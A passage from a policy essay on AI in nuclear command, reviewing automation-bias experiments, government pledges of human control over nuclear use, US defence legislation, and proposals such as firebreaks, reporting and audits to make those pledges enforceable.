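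Like officers, doctors are trained professionals who make serious decisions with incomplete evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, although all 44 had taken 20 hours of AI training. Because the second group received sound advice, the gap shows how far the advice influenced the doctors, but not whether they would have done better without any.

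In one American court, by contrast, the human decision was more than a formality. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the court saw an algorithm's recommendation on bail. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, and always following it would have made them worse.

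In the largest of these experiments on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice sometimes from a human and sometimes from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them better judges of the advice.

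Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. They found no such tendency in two studies with 605 and 904 participants, or in a third with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The third took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants unusually wary. The results are also consistent with people deferring too much to both kinds of adviser.

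Earlier work had also found that people monitor less carefully when they have a computer aid. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students with no aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

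None of these experiments tested officers facing a nuclear warning, where the stakes might make people more sceptical of a computer's advice and the shortage of time might make them less so. Responses have also varied in real operations, since the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system and Petrov did not trust his. The evidence suggests that a person's presence does not guarantee an independent check, and that training, workload and access to other information affect how good the check is. It does not establish that people generally approve whatever a computer recommends.

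### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises of human control since 2022, with important differences in wording. The table gives the operative words of each promise.

| Statement | Wording | Which human? | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The president decides; the person in the loop can be anyone | Yes, if "critical" |
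| Joint paper by the US, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Not specified | Yes, if "critical" |
| British Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Human "political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political leaders | Not explicitly |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not specified | No |
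| Russian report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The president decides, under the doctrine it cites | Not explicitly |
| US report to the same conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | As in 2022 | Yes |

The five nuclear states that the treaty recognises have therefore all accepted some form of the principle. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of these statements.

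Russia's paper is the newest. *Messages from Moscow*, an online commentary on it, treats it as the first Russian statement of this kind and finds it encouraging. The paper also promises a role for the country's "highest military and political leadership". One English translation calls this role "strict control", but the version Kimball quotes calls it "strict oversight", which could mean much less.

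The original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained almost the same promise as the joint paper, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. He adds that the joint paper never mentions AI. This omission is less of a weakness, because a promise about human control should apply to a simple relay as much as to a learned classifier.

### Which human, and how much of the decision?

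The Biden–Xi wording leaves much unsettled, as three hypothetical arrangements show. In the first, a president hears several advisers and then decides. In the second, a brigadier with advance permission fires a battlefield missile after losing contact with the capital. In the third, a duty officer in a bunker turns a key because a computer has reported an attack and he has orders to believe it. A human controls the final act in all three. The wording excludes a launch that no person orders but does not stop a leader from delegating the decision to an officer.

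The promise of a human decision does not specify which human, so a state can keep it with either an assertive or a delegative system, in Feaver's terms. This omission may be deliberate, because a government that relies on predelegation, or wants its enemies to think it does, has good reason not to say who would decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) describes the problem that Biden and Xi addressed as leaders outsourcing to a machine the judgement about whether or how to start a nuclear war. Delegating that judgement to a general is a separate problem that long predates AI.

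The British strategy comes closest to answering the question, because political control excludes a general who acts on his own view. But Britain also gives its submarine commanders sealed letters from the prime minister. A commander who opens one is under political control only if those written instructions still count as control after the prime minister is dead.

The promise of a human decision also leaves a gap for machine advice. The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision, so it would allow a machine to detect an attack, rank the possible replies and recommend one. The American and joint statements of 2022 are broader because they also cover actions critical to "informing" the decision. But neither defines which actions are critical, and a person watching a screen could count as a human in the loop even without being able to check what appears on it. An official who checked only 20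 of 100 recommendations before approving them all would still be in the loop for all 100.

### From promise to law

American law adds little so far. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the part of the 2025 defence authorisation act that Hays quotes, the US Congress said that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section contains no prohibition, penalty or duty to report. Congress also encouraged the use of AI for early-warning networks, strategic communications and more efficient planning, but called for particular care.

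Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorisation stays "firmly under human control". This claim is stronger than the text supports, because the provision protects only the steps that follow the president's decision.

The next year's act, which became law in December 2025, dealt with military AI in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new team to set standards for testing AI models across the Pentagon, and a security policy that must address corrupted training data. These rules could improve advisory systems in nuclear command if the Pentagon applies them there. The overview lists no rule specifically about nuclear use, and the Federation of American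 Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, which covers the nuclear side of the same act, lists no rule about AI. Both summaries are selective and may omit a minor provision.

Congress is considering a firmer rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the act for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill, also in June 2026. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)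 describes its future as uncertain after elections that will change control of both chambers.

The difference between policy and law matters more than usual now. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, told the Pentagon to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. The dispute was not about nuclear command. But if suppliers may not set limits, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's policies. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite one of those policies, its directive on autonomous weapons. The Senate's ban would make one nuclear use of AI clearly unlawful, which section 1638 does not do.

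### Is a small promise worth having?

Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement with the United States a "valuable first step". Rivals can agree on a sentence this short without revealing how their command systems work, whereas a promise that specified who may fire, and on what evidence, would expose details that every nuclear state keeps secret. Shanahan adds that launch by machine is relatively easy to prohibit because its dangers are well understood. Negotiators might reasonably take the agreement they can get and build on it.

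Critics object that governments have given up something they never wanted. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, and that the real danger is AI's influence on human decisions. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that ruling out an AI that seizes control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already found that the main international initiatives did not adequately address decision-support systems.

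The critics are right about where most of the risk lies, but they are too confident that governments will never be tempted to automate. Soviet planners considered a crewless system, American strategists have proposed an automatic mode, and the British survey experiments found some sign that automated threats can make people more cautious. A government that has publicly promised human control would have to break or withdraw its promise before it could openly make such a threat. The promise is easiest to obtain now, while few governments want to give up human control.

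Promising a human decision may also calm suspicions. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that an enemy is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. But a promise can help only as far as the other side believes it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* also found it unclear whether the United States or China had taken any step in line with their 2024 statement.

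On balance, the pledge is worth keeping because it rules out one rare and terrible arrangement. It becomes harmful if governments cite it as proof that they have dealt with AI in nuclear command, because it does not restrict the uses they are pursuing.

### Proposals to make the promise operational

Several proposals from 2026 try to turn the principle into rules that engineers and officers could follow. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must provide the operational safeguards. Kimball gives the most detailed list.

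He wants automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, so a false alarm could not directly trigger a launch. Engineers could inspect this separation, since it is easier to verify that a cable is missing than to verify how a learned system behaves. But the alarm would still reach a person, and the firebreak would not help if that person believed it.

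Kimball's second measure would bar AI software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or from devising new targets and responses once nuclear weapons had been used. This conflicts with Congress's wish for more efficient planning and with Lin's view that planning is an area where AI could help. The disagreement is partly about scope. A program that calculates fuel or finds two bombers on the same route has little influence over what a president can choose, while one that decides which options reach the president has a great deal. A workable rule would probably have to distinguish between these uses, and an enemy could not tell from outside whether a planning staff had followed it.

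For that reason Kimball also proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to address its risks. In his September editorial he also proposes independent audits and technical talks on firebreaks. The reporting idea builds on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such a resolution cannot compel states, and they would be unlikely to publish alarm thresholds. They could still disclose which functions use AI, who has to approve a change, and whether an independent body has tested the system.

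Kimball also proposes that nuclear states abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would reduce a machine's real authority without regulating AI. A president who did not have to respond within minutes would have time to question the advice, consult people who had not used the same system, and wait for evidence from the ground. In the earlier calculation, this change cut the system's share of decisions from 72 to 36 per cent. It is also the hardest to obtain, since states with vulnerable forces may believe their safety depends on a fast reply.

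Some steps need no treaty. Shanahan would require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options, so that a president could at least ask for a view that did not depend on it. The Senate's draft would create a repository of failures and near misses in military AI and require that autonomous weapons record the data and logic behind their target selection. Congress could extend both requirements to systems that advise on nuclear use.

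None of the pledges in the table requires officers to catch errors in the advice they receive. A nuclear command could also use the method of the medical experiment to test how well they do so, by planting errors in the advice given during exercises and counting how many the officers catch under realistic time limits and with the information they would really have.
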